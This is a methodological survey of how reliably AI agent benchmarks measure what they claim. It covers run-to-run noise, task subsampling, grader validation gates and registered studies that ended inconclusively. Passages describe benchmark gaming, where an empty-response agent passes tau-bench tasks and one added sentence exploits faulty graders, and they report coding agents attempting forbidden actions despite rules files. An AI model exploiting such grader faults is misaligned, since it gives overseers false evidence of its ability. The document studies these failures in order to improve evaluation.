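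Nguyen's third candidate gained 4.10 points on the 128 tasks, which was 2.9 times the standard deviation that rerunning both agents would produce, so the two agents very probably do differ on those tasks. The candidate failed the registered test because that test was designed to measure whether the gain would extend to other code repositories, and so treated the 19 repositories as the independent units. The test's p-value of 0.0405 implies a standard error of roughly 2.2 points, compared with 1.4 from run-to-run noise alone. Most of the net gain came from three repositories with only 27 of the tasks. Someone who maintained only those 19 repositories would have had good reason to adopt the candidate, although Nguyen compared the gain with run-to-run noise only after seeing the result.

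Question sets with the same average score can differ in whether more of the noise comes from variation between runs or between questions. Keller and colleagues analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks, using statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty and each language model's ability. The language models averaged roughly 83% on both a set of questions about simple tables and a set about formal logic. They answered each table question more consistently across runs, but their results varied more between table questions. Repeated runs would therefore improve the precision of the logic score more than that of the table score, while new questions would help the table score more. The questions had short answers, so the amounts of both kinds of variation may be quite different for agents that work through long tasks.

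### How much of a benchmark gives the same verdict

A team short of money might run only part of a benchmark. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* estimates how large that part must be, using public records in which many agents had already completed every task. A program revealed the results for two agents task by task in random order, and after a set share of the tasks it had to declare that one agent led by more than a threshold, declare that it did not, or leave the comparison unresolved. The program repeated this with at least 500 orders for every pair. A share of the tasks counted as enough if it met three targets:

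- the program reached the wrong verdict in at most 5% of the cases where the full benchmark showed a lead above the threshold, and in at most 5% of the others;
- in at most 5% of cases did it reach a verdict before seeing the required mix of tasks, such as a proportionate number from each code repository;
- it left at most 25% of comparisons unresolved.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Pairs of agents | Share needed for any lead | For a lead above 5 points | For a lead above 10 points |
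|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (using apps through code) | 585 | 153 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench (customer service) | 278 | 6 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 78 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | 276 | more than 95% | 55% | 35% |

With a quarter of the tasks, the program met the targets for errors and coverage on both SWE-bench sets but missed the target for unresolved comparisons, leaving 56% unresolved on SWE-bench Lite and 94% on SWE-bench Verified. Reporting only the error rate would have made a quarter of the tasks look sufficient. On SWE-bench Lite, 27% of comparisons remained unresolved even with 95% of the tasks. When a lead of any size counts, a single task can decide the result on the full benchmark, and the last few tasks can reverse it.

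SWE-bench Verified required 90% of its tasks partly because the coverage rule withholds a verdict until every repository has its quota. As the share of tasks rose from 75% to 90%, more samples met the quotas and the unresolved share fell below the target. A looser rule would require fewer tasks but increase the risk of missing a repository where the trailing agent does better. Close contests do not explain the 90%, since the lead was more than 10 points in 54 of the 77 pairs with a leader, and the share of tasks needed was the same at every threshold.

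Running the cheapest tasks first worked poorly on tau-bench. The cheapest quarter of the tasks cost only 11.5% of the total but never contained the required mix of airline, retail and telecom tasks. When the program's verdict had to rest on that quarter, it missed four of the five leads above 5 points. With only six pairs of agents, this result suggests a risk but doesn't reliably estimate its size.

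These percentages measure agreement with the completed record, which is also noisy. If single-run scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so a lead of 1 or 2 points on the full benchmark could easily reverse if both agents ran again. Running nine tenths of SWE-bench Verified may therefore be enough to reproduce a result that was due to chance. The replay also provides no evidence about new tasks, since it only reorders old ones.

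### What has to be repeated

The right unit of replication is whatever the claim generalises over. Testing whether one scaffold beats another on new tasks requires many tasks, but testing whether a method of producing scaffolds works requires many scaffolds produced by that method. More tasks can't make up for having only a few scaffolds.

In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had a language model write a scaffold for playing ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The model received the results from five games and revised the scaffold twice. They measured the improvement on twenty other games, using a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards completed levels and efficient play. They started each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort from scratch three times, for 27 independent lineages. The average score on the twenty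 games rose by 2.8 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 7.4.

Each version of the scaffolds produced 540 game results, 20 from each of 27 lineages. Because the 20 results within a lineage all come from one scaffold and lineages differed widely, the precision of the average change depends mainly on the number of lineages. Three lineages that began with the same model, effort setting and instructions changed by +33, −15 and −11 points. Across all 27, the standard deviation of the change was 11.9 points, which gives a standard error of 2.3 (11.9/√27). The smallest average change the study could detect was therefore about 6.4 points, or 6.7 with an allowance for the small sample. Detecting a gain of 3 points, close to the one observed, would have required about 126 lineages.

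Running the existing scaffolds more times would probably have helped little. Lehmann and Vahdati ran one finished scaffold ten times on the same twenty games, and its scores ranged from 43 to 55 with a standard deviation of 4.0. If every scaffold were that noisy, unlimited runs would lower the detectable change only from 6.7 points to 5.9, because most of the spread would reflect real differences between lineages. This estimate depends on one scaffold, which Lehmann and Vahdati picked after seeing the results. If the standard deviation were 8, unlimited runs would lower the detectable change to 2.1 points. Adding lineages would also be cheaper than repeating runs. A study with 126 lineages would cost about $85,000 in total, while evaluating every scaffold ten times instead of once would have added about $145,000.

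Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, measured the two sources of noise separately for seven methods that automatically improve an agent's prompts, stored skills, memory or scaffold. They ran the methods 1,030 times in all and evaluated each resulting agent up to 16 times. The noise in evaluating one agent, σ, had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 4.5 points. The true quality of the agents that a method produced on different runs varied with a standard deviation, τ, of anywhere from 0 to 12.3 points. Someone choosing between two finished agents on the same test needs to consider only σ. Someone comparing two methods faces both, because each new use of a method produces a different agent. To detect a difference of Δ with 80% power, the number of independent runs of each method must be at least

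N = 2 × (2.8/Δ)² × (τ² + σ²).

Evaluating each agent more often reduces σ and leaves τ as it was.

Published comparisons usually use too few runs to reliably detect the improvements they report. Zeng and colleagues collected 171 results from nine papers and found that the proposed method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. Only six of the results were averages over more than one run of the method. To detect a lead of 3.4 points, researchers would need about five runs per method on SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks, and about 23 on Terminal-Bench. With one run each, a comparison of four methods on Terminal-Bench would identify the best one 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

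Some papers report gains of 10 to 40 points, which are too large to be noise. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest of these gains and found that adding one sentence to the original agent's instructions typically reproduced 90% of the gain. The sentence usually exploited a fault in the test, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. After they repaired the grading, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. Replication would not have exposed these faults, because the gain would have appeared every time.

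Leaderboards have a similar problem as comparisons of models, because each entry combines a model with a scaffold. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, the same model solved 63.5% of the bugs with one scaffold and 34.9% with the other. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 30,859 episodes from 22 benchmarks and calculated how reliably each benchmark ranks its entries. Their measure, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the models or model-scaffold pairs being ranked. It was between 0.94 and 0.99 for specific model-scaffold pairs, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models. Adding any number of similar tasks would raise the figure for models by at most 0.10, because the main obstacle is that most models ran with very few scaffolds.

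The high figures for pairs need careful interpretation because the measure rises when a leaderboard includes both very weak and very strong agents. A value of 0.97 does not mean that the agent in fifth place is really better than the one in sixth. The estimates for models are also uncertain, since the nine benchmarks with published design details had only two or three scaffolds each. For ranking models across many kinds of work, Hardy and colleagues project that the same number of tasks would give a reliability of 0.44 if they all came from one benchmark and 0.75 if spread over nine.

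## Eligibility gates: what must pass before the confirmatory run

A power calculation assumes that the scores measure what the team wants to know. If the grader is faulty, running more episodes makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026; not the Chen from the study of signed requirements) analysed 4,320 episodes in which four agents handled retail customer-service tasks from tau-bench. The recorded scores gave an overall success rate of 94.3% and put the top two agents only 0.3 points apart (95% interval −0.8 to 1.4). But many failed episodes had been scored as successes. With correct scores, the overall success rate was 65.5%, and the agent that had ranked first was 8.8 points behind the one that had ranked second (interval 2.0 to 15.6).

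A confirmatory run can also mislead if the treatment is never applied. If a new scaffold adds a search tool but the agent never calls it, a large evaluation will produce a precise estimate of no effect. The team may then conclude that search doesn't help, although the evaluation didn't test search.

Teams can use eligibility gates to catch such faults before opening the sealed tasks. A gate can apply to the tasks, the instrument (the test harness and grader), the treatment (whatever differs between the agents) or the study as a whole.

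| Gate on | What the team checks | Risk without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Each task is solvable, and scores can move in the direction of interest | Impossible or trivial tasks hide a real difference |
| Instrument | The harness runs properly and the grader gives the right verdict on known answers | Scoring faults look like differences between agents |
| Treatment | The change reaches the agent, and nothing else changes | A null result may only mean that nobody tested the idea |
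| Whole study | The agents and measures can answer the question | The team pays for a full run that reaches no verdict |

### Testing the grader with known answers

The simplest way to test a grader is to give it work whose correct score the team already knows. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests agents on aircraft emergencies in a simulated cockpit, runs two programs on every candidate task. The first submits immediately without taking any action and must score 0. The second follows a reference solution and must score 1 without breaking a safety rule.

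Testing an agent that does nothing would have exposed a serious fault in tau-bench. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that only returned empty responses was marked successful on 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader counted an empty response to them as a success. Zhu and colleagues call this a failure of task validity, which requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. They also assessed outcome validity, which requires that the grader reports success if and only if the agent has completed the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and one allowed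 an agent to score 100% without completing any task.

A grader that accepts the reference solution may still reject other correct ones. *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of agents that program video games, therefore also requires a second implementation with the same behaviour to pass. The grader must also reject incorrect solutions, and whether it does depends on the test inputs. Zhu and colleagues give the example of ReLU, a function that turns every negative number into zero. If a test uses only negative inputs, a program that always returns zero will pass.

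Some faults appear only when the grader and the harness are used together. In Chen's case, the benchmark's scoring function gave the right verdict. It reset the shop's database, ran the reference solution to find the correct final state, and compared that with a record of the agent's final state. But it then failed to restore the agent's version of the database. The benchmark's own software reads the verdict only once, so the fault doesn't affect it. Chen's harness scored each episode again after it ended, and so graded the reference solution instead of the agent's work.

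Chen corrected the scores by replaying the agents' recorded actions on a clean database. The correction lowered one agent's score by 24.0 points and another's by 33.6, so a team comparing two agents under the same grader can't assume that a grading fault will affect both scores equally.

Chen also assembled eight checks that could have caught the fault. Five concern the state of the environment. For example, scoring an episode twice must give the same verdict, and scoring must leave the database unchanged. The other three use cases with known verdicts: an episode in which the agent accomplishes nothing must fail, while the reference solution and an accepted alternative spelling of an answer must pass. To test the checks, Chen planted 21 defective versions of the scoring function in three settings. The defect measurably changed the function's behaviour in 57 of the 63 combinations, and the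 checks caught 54 of these. The three misses all came from one version, which suppressed its own error messages and so kept the relevant check from applying. Chen wrote all the defects, so this result does not estimate the share of unknown faults the checks would catch. The checks also could not be used on a second benchmark, because its software did not let an outside harness reconstruct the correct final state. Still, scoring a finished episode twice takes almost no extra work, and any team can do it with the harness it plans to use.

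If the grader is a language model, the team needs human verdicts to compare with the model's. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends validating automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample.

### A pilot without effects

A model can look incapable if it gives the right answer in a format the software can't read. Chen and colleagues guarded against this in their study of signed requirements by running a pilot on six development tasks from a separate domain. The pilot tested only whether the software worked. The researchers did not compare the decisions with the correct ones or estimate any effect. The pilot could pass only if format failures in the final decisions were at most 10% overall and at most 25% under each method. Two intermediate steps also had limits of 10%. If the pilot failed, the study had to stop until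 the researchers registered a new version of the plan.

The first pilot failed. Under the two methods that passed requirements on as an ordinary structured message, 67% of attempts to write the message failed. The software also could not read any verdicts from the language model that checked the decisions. The model under test had imitated the worked example in its prompt too closely and wrapped its answers in an extra label. The researchers made the parser remove the label, added a sentence to the instructions, and applied both changes to every method. The new parser could read all 58 of the old verdicts, and the second pilot had no format failures.

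Without this gate, the main study would probably have greatly overstated the advantage of a checking program over the model checker. The study's rules counted an unreadable verdict as no objection, so the model checker would have appeared to catch none of the bad decisions, and the program's advantage would have appeared to be about 79 percentage points. In the actual study, the program caught 78.7% of the bad decisions and the model checker caught 59.0%, a difference of about 20 points.

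The limits were still loose enough that the pilot would have passed if one method had 25% format failures and the others had none, although the researchers planned to detect differences of about 12 points. A limit on the difference in format failure rates between methods would protect the comparison better, but a pilot on six tasks is too small to measure that difference precisely.

Chen and colleagues later added two more models without piloting them. One, gpt-oss-20b, failed to produce a usable list of requirements on 22% of tasks, which would have exceeded the 10% limit. It is debatable whether this was a fault in the instrument, since a model that can't write the list correctly would also cause trouble in real use. A pilot would have required the researchers to settle that question before they saw the results.

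### Checking that the treatment arrives

A treatment gate should show that the intended change took place and that nothing else changed. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) studied agents that play a card game, blocking certain kinds of move to see how the scores changed. A check before every full run confirmed that the blocking code, when switched off, reproduced 1,000 earlier games action for action, with no mismatches. Another check confirmed that the code and the later analysis gave the same classification for all 24,838 moves that a block would affect.

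A team usually can't replay a language-model agent's episode exactly, so it has to compare the inputs instead. In *Skill Roulette*, Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) plan to study when coding agents use "skills", files of instructions an agent can load if a task calls for them. In one experiment, they will add to the system prompt a sentence that discourages or conflicts with using a skill. Before collecting data, they will compare the first request each scaffold sends to the model with and without the sentence, and confirm that nothing else differs. A team testing a new tool could also count how often the agent calls it in development episodes and require a minimum.

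A treatment check made after the run can only limit what the researchers claim. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment on how personal AI agents handle claims sent by someone else's agent. One of the registered treatment checks failed, so the researchers had to treat that round as exploratory. They also limited how many times an agent could verify a claim, but only through an instruction in the prompt. By their own count, agents exceeded the limit in 40 of 1,902 trials.

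### No misses in 60 trials

Lee and colleagues admit a task and its matching skill only if the agent loads that skill in all of 60 trials. They have written four tasks, each with one matching skill, and plan 20,400 trials with four scaffolds and two models to learn how a skill's description, competing skills and the wording of a task affect whether the agent loads the right skill. If an agent often ignored the skill even under ideal conditions, the researchers could not tell whether a low loading rate in a later experiment came from the change they were testing or from a poor match between skill and task.

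The researchers use 60 trials per task, based on the zero-event bound, by which 59 trials without a miss are enough to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 95%. Testing all four tasks once takes 240 trials and would cost about $36 at the prices in their cost estimate.

When a task fails, the researchers look for a fault in the wording or the set-up, revise the task or its skill, and repeat the gate. They repeat it for only that task if they revised the task itself, but for all four tasks if they revised the skill, because each skill also serves as a distractor in the other three tasks.

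After all four tasks have passed, Lee and colleagues will run 60 new trials per task as the baseline for later comparisons. The gate trials would make a biased baseline. A pair with a true rate of 97% has a 16% chance of passing, and if it does, its rate in the 60 gate trials will be 100%, which is 3 points too high. Later conditions would then look worse even if they changed nothing. New trials of the same pair would average 97%.

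The new trials correct the estimate for the admitted pairs, but the selection still affects which pairs are in the study. The 95% confidence applies to a single attempt at the gate. If the researchers tried five pairs, each with a true rate of exactly 95%, the chance that at least one would pass is 21%. Lee and colleagues promise to report every failed gate, so readers can see how many attempts it took. They apply the gate to only one of the eight combinations of scaffold and model, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, and revise the tasks until that combination passes. They warn that the wording may therefore suit it better than the other seven, which could favour it in comparisons.

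### Room to rise and fall

A rate near 100% suits an experiment on what makes agents overlook a skill, but it leaves little room for an increase. Lee and colleagues also want to know whether telling an agent to use skills makes it use them more. For that experiment, they test 16 versions of each skill's name and description and choose the one with an observed rate closest to 50%. Most of these rates come from only ten trials per version. With ten trials, a version with a true rate of 70% has about a 10% chance of scoring exactly 50%, so the chosen version's true rate may not be close to 50%. They again run new trials of the chosen version for the comparison.

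Starting near 50% leaves room for change in both directions, but changes are harder to detect because results vary most there. With the planned numbers of trials, a single comparison has a 53% chance of detecting a 25-point fall from 95% and an 18% chance of detecting a 25-point change from 50%. Part of this gap exists because the baseline has 60 trials and the 50% version has 10.

*The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (Salomon, Israel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving a model a persona, such as a minimalist startup engineer, changes the code it writes. The plan included a difficulty gate, which blocked the main run if the models' pass rates without a persona fell outside a set range. Pilots showed that the tasks were too easy, and the researchers could not make them hard enough without making them artificial. Before the main run, they signed an amendment that demoted correctness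 from a main outcome but kept others, including the length and consistency of the code. In the main run, the two models scored 92% and 97% without a persona, so no persona could have raised the first model's score by more than 8 percentage points or the second's by more than 3.

A baseline near the ceiling still left room to detect harm. One model's score fell from 92% to 67% when it was given the persona of a research librarian, partly because it wrote no code in 12 of 60 responses. A headroom gate should therefore depend on whether the team is looking for improvement or harm, and a team looking only for harm can accept a baseline near the ceiling.

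A benchmark may also fail to separate a good result from an empty one. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) examines studies that use language models as stand-ins for human participants. If a simulation passes when its effect is equivalent to the human effect within a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, an empty simulation, which never shows any effect, may also pass when the human effect is small. In an archive of 70 experiments, the empty simulation passed 42 of the 58 comparisons that GPT-4 passed. Researchers can calculate how often an empty simulation would pass before they run any model. In this case they added the calculation after seeing the results of their first study, so it could serve only as a diagnosis and not as a gate.

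### Dropping tasks changes the question

A team may want to remove tasks that agents always fail or always solve, since these don't affect the difference in the number of tasks solved. But removing them increases the difference in solve rate. Suppose scaffold A solves 60 of 200 tasks and scaffold B solves 66, and neither solves any of 100 tasks in that set. B's gain is 3 percentage points on the full set and 6 on the remaining 100 tasks. A team that wants a gain of at least 5 points would reject B based on the full set and adopt it based on the reduced one. Either set can be reasonable, but the team has to choose before the run and say which kind of task its result describes.

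Dropping the tasks that the old agent can't solve may also hide an improvement. If only the new scaffold can open PDF files, the old one will fail every task that needs them, and a gate based on its results will remove the tasks where the new scaffold helps. It is safer to drop a task only when there is evidence that it is broken, such as a failing reference solution.

Choosing tasks by their results in the confirmatory run is much worse. Suppose agents A and B are equally good, each with a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. If the team keeps only the tasks that A failed, in order to study "hard" tasks, A scores zero on them and B scores about 50%.

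The same bias can enter while researchers build a benchmark. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) sought tasks that an agent can solve only if it has a document setting out an organisation's own conventions. The researchers ran each candidate task five times under each of several conditions, with and without the document, and revised or discarded tasks on which it did not make a clear enough difference. A task can pass this screen by luck even if the document has no effect. If the agent succeeded half the time either way, about 3.5% of such tasks (seven in 200) would still show at least four successes in five runs with the document and at most one in five without it. The paper therefore treats any statistic from the screening runs as descriptive. Estimating the document's effect would require new runs on the retained tasks.

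### A gate on the whole study

Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, used a cheap gate to check whether an expensive experiment could work. The experiment tested two predictions about groups of agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. The first was that when agents bet against each other, differences in their winnings match differences in how much they know. The second was about how the average position of agents choosing among 16 places, numbered 0 to 15, responds to competing rewards. In one earlier attempt with a small model, the agents had stayed scattered regardless of the rewards.

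The gate tested whether the new model responded to each reward separately. With a bonus only at place 0, the agents' average position had to be 5.5 or lower. With rewards that peaked at place 12, it had to be 9.5 or higher. Agents that chose at random would average 7.5. In a third check, agents received a private clue about an uncertain event, and their stated probabilities had to reflect at least half of the information in it. The model passed all three checks. They cost $8.76, under a cap of $30, and the whole project cost $138.76.

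Qian also registered three possible verdicts: *pass*, *clean negative* and *CAP*, meaning that the study cannot answer the question. For a clean negative, the instrument had to work and the predictions had to fail systematically and by more than the noise. If the study neither passed nor met these conditions, the verdict was CAP, and Qian had to name the gate responsible and explain what would remove the obstacle. If the only verdicts were "pass" and "fail", a researcher could easily present a test that never worked as evidence against the theory.

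The betting prediction met its main criteria, but the overall verdict was CAP. The prediction about rewards applies only while the agents remain spread out, and in all 72 runs they gathered too closely. The gate did not test for this, although its results contained a warning. With the bonus at place 0, the average position was 0.0 in all four runs, so practically every agent stood on the same spot. Checking how far the agents spread out under competing rewards might have revealed the problem before the full run.

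### What makes a gate sound

The team needs to set the threshold before it has the gate's results, just as it chooses the smallest effect of interest before it has any scores. It should also run the gate on development data, so that it doesn't open the sealed tasks before the confirmatory run.

As far as possible, the gate should not reveal the treatment effect, because a team that sees its new scaffold losing will look harder for faults that hurt it. The team can check that the agent calls a new tool without checking whether the tool raises the score. A gate can still reveal part of the result. Qian set the criteria for the main predictions after the gate, in which three agents had stated exactly the right probabilities in the simplest betting set-up. When agents do that, the predicted match between knowledge and winnings follows mathematically, so Qian could expect part of the first result,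 though not the results for the more complicated set-ups.

The plan must also state what happens if the gate fails. The team might drop the task, repair the instrument and repeat the gate, or stop the study. Software can help enforce the rule. In an earlier version of their project, Salomon and colleagues ran six models instead of the planned two and ignored a warning that the tasks were too easy or too hard. For the final version, their software would not start unless the list of models matched a locked file and somebody had signed the plan at least 24 hours earlier. Qian's analysis script at first recorded gate failures but did not exclude the affected data, although the plan required it.

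Qian's first betting run shows how a rule for repeats can work. The software could read only 36% of the bets in the market, because agents used up their token limit before answering. It replaced the rest with bets spread evenly over all outcomes, and these largely determined who won. Qian fixed the fault and repeated the affected parts, but kept the data that had already passed, whether or not the results were welcome. Without such a rule, a researcher could repeat any part of a run that gave a disappointing result by claiming it was faulty.

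Finally, the team should report every failed attempt at a gate, because passing on the first try is better evidence than passing on the sixth, as the calculation for Lee and colleagues' tasks shows.

### When strict gates narrow the study

Tasks that pass strict gates can differ from the work that people give to agents. *GameLogicBench* began with about 200 ideas, of which 122 passed construction, calibration and a review by an AI agent, and human reviewers admitted 72. Ideas that are hard to turn into a reliable automatic test are the most likely to drop out, and they may also demand the most judgement. The International Network warns of this pressure to choose tasks that a machine can score easily.

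Lee and colleagues' tasks are also cleaner than much real programming. Each must clearly match one skill, which excludes requests that fit two equally well, and all use a small, purpose-built code repository with no project history. The researchers accept that their rates will not estimate how often agents overlook skills in established projects.

A gate on prior ability also narrows the result. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measures whether a model's answers are consistent with its own evaluations. On multiple-choice benchmarks, the researchers count only questions that the model answers correctly in their original form. This prevents them from mistaking ignorance for inconsistency, but the result no longer covers questions that the model gets wrong. Because they apply the gate to each model separately, they also score weak models on different, and probably easier, questions than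 strong ones. A difference in consistency rates between models may therefore partly reflect the difference in questions.

How much this matters depends on the claim. Researchers who want to know whether a vague description makes agents overlook a skill need a task on which agents reliably load the skill when the description is clear. They also need the ambiguous tasks if they want to estimate how often agents overlook skills in ordinary work. A team can do both if its gates separate broken tasks from difficult or untidy ones. It should remove a task whose grader rejects correct work, but it can register the untidy tasks as a second set and report their results separately.

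## Registered studies that stopped early or reached no verdict

In 2026 several researchers published records of studies that they stopped before the main run or finished without answering their question. Most had written their plans in advance, so readers can compare them with the outcomes. Some studies produced no data, and others produced data too weak to support an answer. One ended with a clear negative answer, the only one of these outcomes that is evidence against the idea being tested.

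### A $205 experiment that failed a free check

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations while it writes. Developers usually choose the vector's strength in ordinary chat. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, asked whether the same strength has the same effect when the model works as an agent. In five of the six comparisons that passed the study's validity check, the strength needed for half the full effect clearly differed between chat and agent.

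Pinto next registered an experiment to test whether the scaffold causes the difference. It would edit the scaffold's formatting instructions, keep the task information the same, and measure whether the required strength changed. The experiment would have cost about $205. Before launch, a free check had to show that a measurement requiring only a pass of the model over each prompt, with no generated text, could rank the proposed edits. The measurement could not rank them in any of the six combinations of model family and measurement point, so the planning software blocked the launch.

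Pinto also tried a placebo edit with no content, which helped explain the failures. In some combinations the reference measurements were inadequate, a fault in the instrument, and in others the edit had removed real information. Neither money nor statistical power was the obstacle.

Pinto then checked whether a smaller version of the experiment could have gone ahead. If the gate had been based only on the first measurement point, two model families would have passed, the minimum needed to proceed. Pinto rejected this option because it meant choosing the measurement point after seeing which one passed.

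The plan included two figures for the experiment, each with a version prepared for a null result. Pinto withdrew both figures because the experiment never ran and so had not found a null result. The paper reports a weaker test, with three doses and a different behaviour, to show that editing a scaffold can change the model's response, but it does not claim that such an edit changes the required strength.

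### Robot guidance that failed its replay

Chen, Huai and colleagues (2026), in *ETA*, built a language-model agent that controls a robot arm and proposes new written guidance for itself after reviewing past attempts. The guidance takes effect only if it passes four checks: an automatic check against the system's fixed rules, a review in a separate context, a replay of the task it came from, and a comparison with the unchanged agent on held-out attempts.

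The researchers rejected two versions of the guidance after the replay and did not schedule the held-out runs. With the first version, the agent failed all three replayed tasks, as did the unchanged agent. The second version had one valid replay, which both agents failed, and the agent with the guidance also opened its gripper too early. Stopping at the replay saved a fair amount of work, since an earlier held-out comparison had taken 60 episodes and about 27 hours of total episode time.

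The single-replay gate was also likely to reject useful guidance. In the earlier comparison, the unchanged agent succeeded in 4 of 30 episodes on the same three tasks. Guidance that doubled this success rate to 27% would still fail a single replay 73% of the time. Reusing the seed does not solve this, because the seed fixes the starting scene but not the model's choices. Such a gate needs several attempts per candidate, or tasks on which the agent usually succeeds.

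The researchers describe their five studies of self-improvement as adaptive and exploratory, since they designed each one after seeing the last. ETA is therefore a set of development runs with a gate, not a registered study that stopped early. No candidate met the stated criteria, but this doesn't show that written experience can't help a robot.

### A clear negative, then a change of rule

In *Two tests of phase-structure features for transition prediction*, Chachamovits (2026) studied a language model rather than an agent. The model read a project's official status and an unverified note that contradicted it, then had to give the official status. Chachamovits tested whether certain patterns in the model's internal states help predict when it will answer wrongly. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen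 correct one.

In the first study, Chachamovits froze the prediction method before scoring it on sealed data. The features would advance only if they raised AUROC by at least 0.05 over a baseline of simpler features, the 99% interval for the gain excluded zero, and a second model showed a gain in the same direction. On 1,136 cases the gain was 0.0009, with an interval from −0.0046 to 0.0069. The second model showed an even smaller gain, which met the third condition, but the first two conditions failed. The whole interval lies far below 0.05, so the features do not provide a gain of the required size for this model and task.

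The second study is harder to interpret. The signed plan was to develop 15 versions of the features on five blocks of data, choose one with the help of a sixth block, and evaluate it once on a seventh. Chachamovits instead applied a new rule to the five development blocks, and no version passed. Only one version had a positive average gain (0.0003), and it was ahead in three of the five blocks when the rule required four. Chachamovits found no amendment authorising the new rule and does not claim to have set it before knowing how the versions performed. An earlier publication described this selection step as already done, but the first run Chachamovits can confirm was on 9 September 2026.

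The signed rule would probably not have changed the outcome, since 14 of the 15 versions made the predictions worse on average. But the study supports only the conclusion that nothing in the development data justified continuing. It has no held-out result, and the last two blocks could not have provided a fresh one because they had already been part of the sealed test in the first study.

### A comparison with 17% power

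Chen, who found the scoring fault in tau-bench, also made a comparison that was inconclusive. Over 3,240 episodes, Chen translated the agent's policy, tool descriptions and error messages into Chinese, separately and together, and measured how often the agent's work broke down. Translating only the tool descriptions and translating all three gave results 1.11 points apart. Chen reports the order of these two results as an observation rather than a finding, because the power analysis gave only a 17% chance of detecting a difference of that size and the episodes came from different periods.

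### Fifteen runs under a minimum of twenty

Many teams put a one-page file of rules in a code repository and expect coding agents to obey it. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) asked whether such a file prevents forbidden actions or merely advises against them. The registered study compared agents given no file, a 278-word rules file, or a neutral file of the same length. It tested three agents on four kinds of forbidden action, in repositories and mock services that Dhuri had built. For three of these kinds, a filter in front of the mock service could block and log forbidden requests.

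Each kind of action had five repositories, so three agents produced 15 runs per arm. The registration required at least 20 observations for a verdict. All four hypotheses about forbidden actions therefore ended without one, which was predictable from the number of repositories and agents before the run.

A fourth agent would have brought the total to 20 runs, but that would hardly have helped. If no agent takes a forbidden action in 20 runs, the true rate could still be 14%, and the registration treated two rates as equivalent only if they were within 10 points. Attempts were also rare. Behind the filter, agents attempted a forbidden request in 3 of 45 runs without the rules file and 2 of 45 with it. If these were the true rates, a study would need about 1,700 runs per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even if the file had prevented every attempt, the study would have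 needed about 120 runs per arm.

An error in the run script removed the most important comparison. For the three kinds of action that involved the mock service, the no-file and rules-file arms always ran behind the filter. Only the neutral arm ran without it, and forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of those 45 runs. Without unfiltered runs from the other arms, nobody can tell whether the rules file would have lowered that number.

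Dhuri's dry run the day before did not prevent the error, although its logs recorded one agent running under a different permission setting from the registered one. Comparing those logs with the registration would have revealed at least one mismatch before the counted run began.

The primary hypothesis was that agents would write fewer bugs with the rules file. Automatic checkers flagged 31 places in the agents' code. Dhuri read each one without knowing which arm it came from and found that all were false alarms. With no real bugs in any arm, all 56 pairs tied, and under the registration this counted as inconclusive. A preliminary check on a few development repositories would probably have shown that there were no bugs for the file to prevent.

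Only one of the nine hypotheses received even partial support. It concerned the cost of running Claude Code, the only agent that completed all 20 ordinary repositories. Another agent, Codex CLI, scored 99.0% on hidden tests without the file but 67.7% with it. Two rules in the file conflicted on these tasks, and Codex CLI followed the one the tests did not reward. Each condition ran only once, so Dhuri cannot say how often this would happen again.

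Dhuri concludes that the rules file acted as advice. That may well be right, but the title goes further than the evidence. For three of the four kinds of forbidden action, the study never measured what agents do when only the rules file restrains them.

### A negative verdict that left the risk open

Some coding benchmark graders now run their tests without network access, partly so that agents cannot look up the solution. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked whether an offline grader wrongly rejects patches (proposed code changes) that the ordinary grader accepted. They registered the hypothesis that the offline option of SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks, would reject at least 3% of such patches. The verdict would be "KILL", meaning that the study did not support the hypothesis, if a complete and valid run fell below the thresholds,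 and "inconclusive" if the run broke its validity conditions.

The run had 281 usable patches, above the required 200, and the offline grader rejected none of them, so the verdict was KILL. But the offline option changed the set-up for only 59 patches, all written in Go, and could not have caused a rejection in the other 222. With no rejections among 59 patches, the true rejection rate for such patches could still be as high as 4.95%. Ruling out a rate of 3% would take 99 such patches with no rejections.

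The registered question was thus easier to answer than the one that matters to someone grading Go code. A loss of 3% across all 281 patches would be about eight patches, or 14% of the 59 that could fail. Zero rejections is good evidence against a rate that high, but not against a rate of 3% among the Go patches. Another eleven patches add doubt because they were unusable after the study's baseline did not reproduce their original acceptance. If the offline option would have rejected all eleven, the weighted loss rate would be 3.90%.

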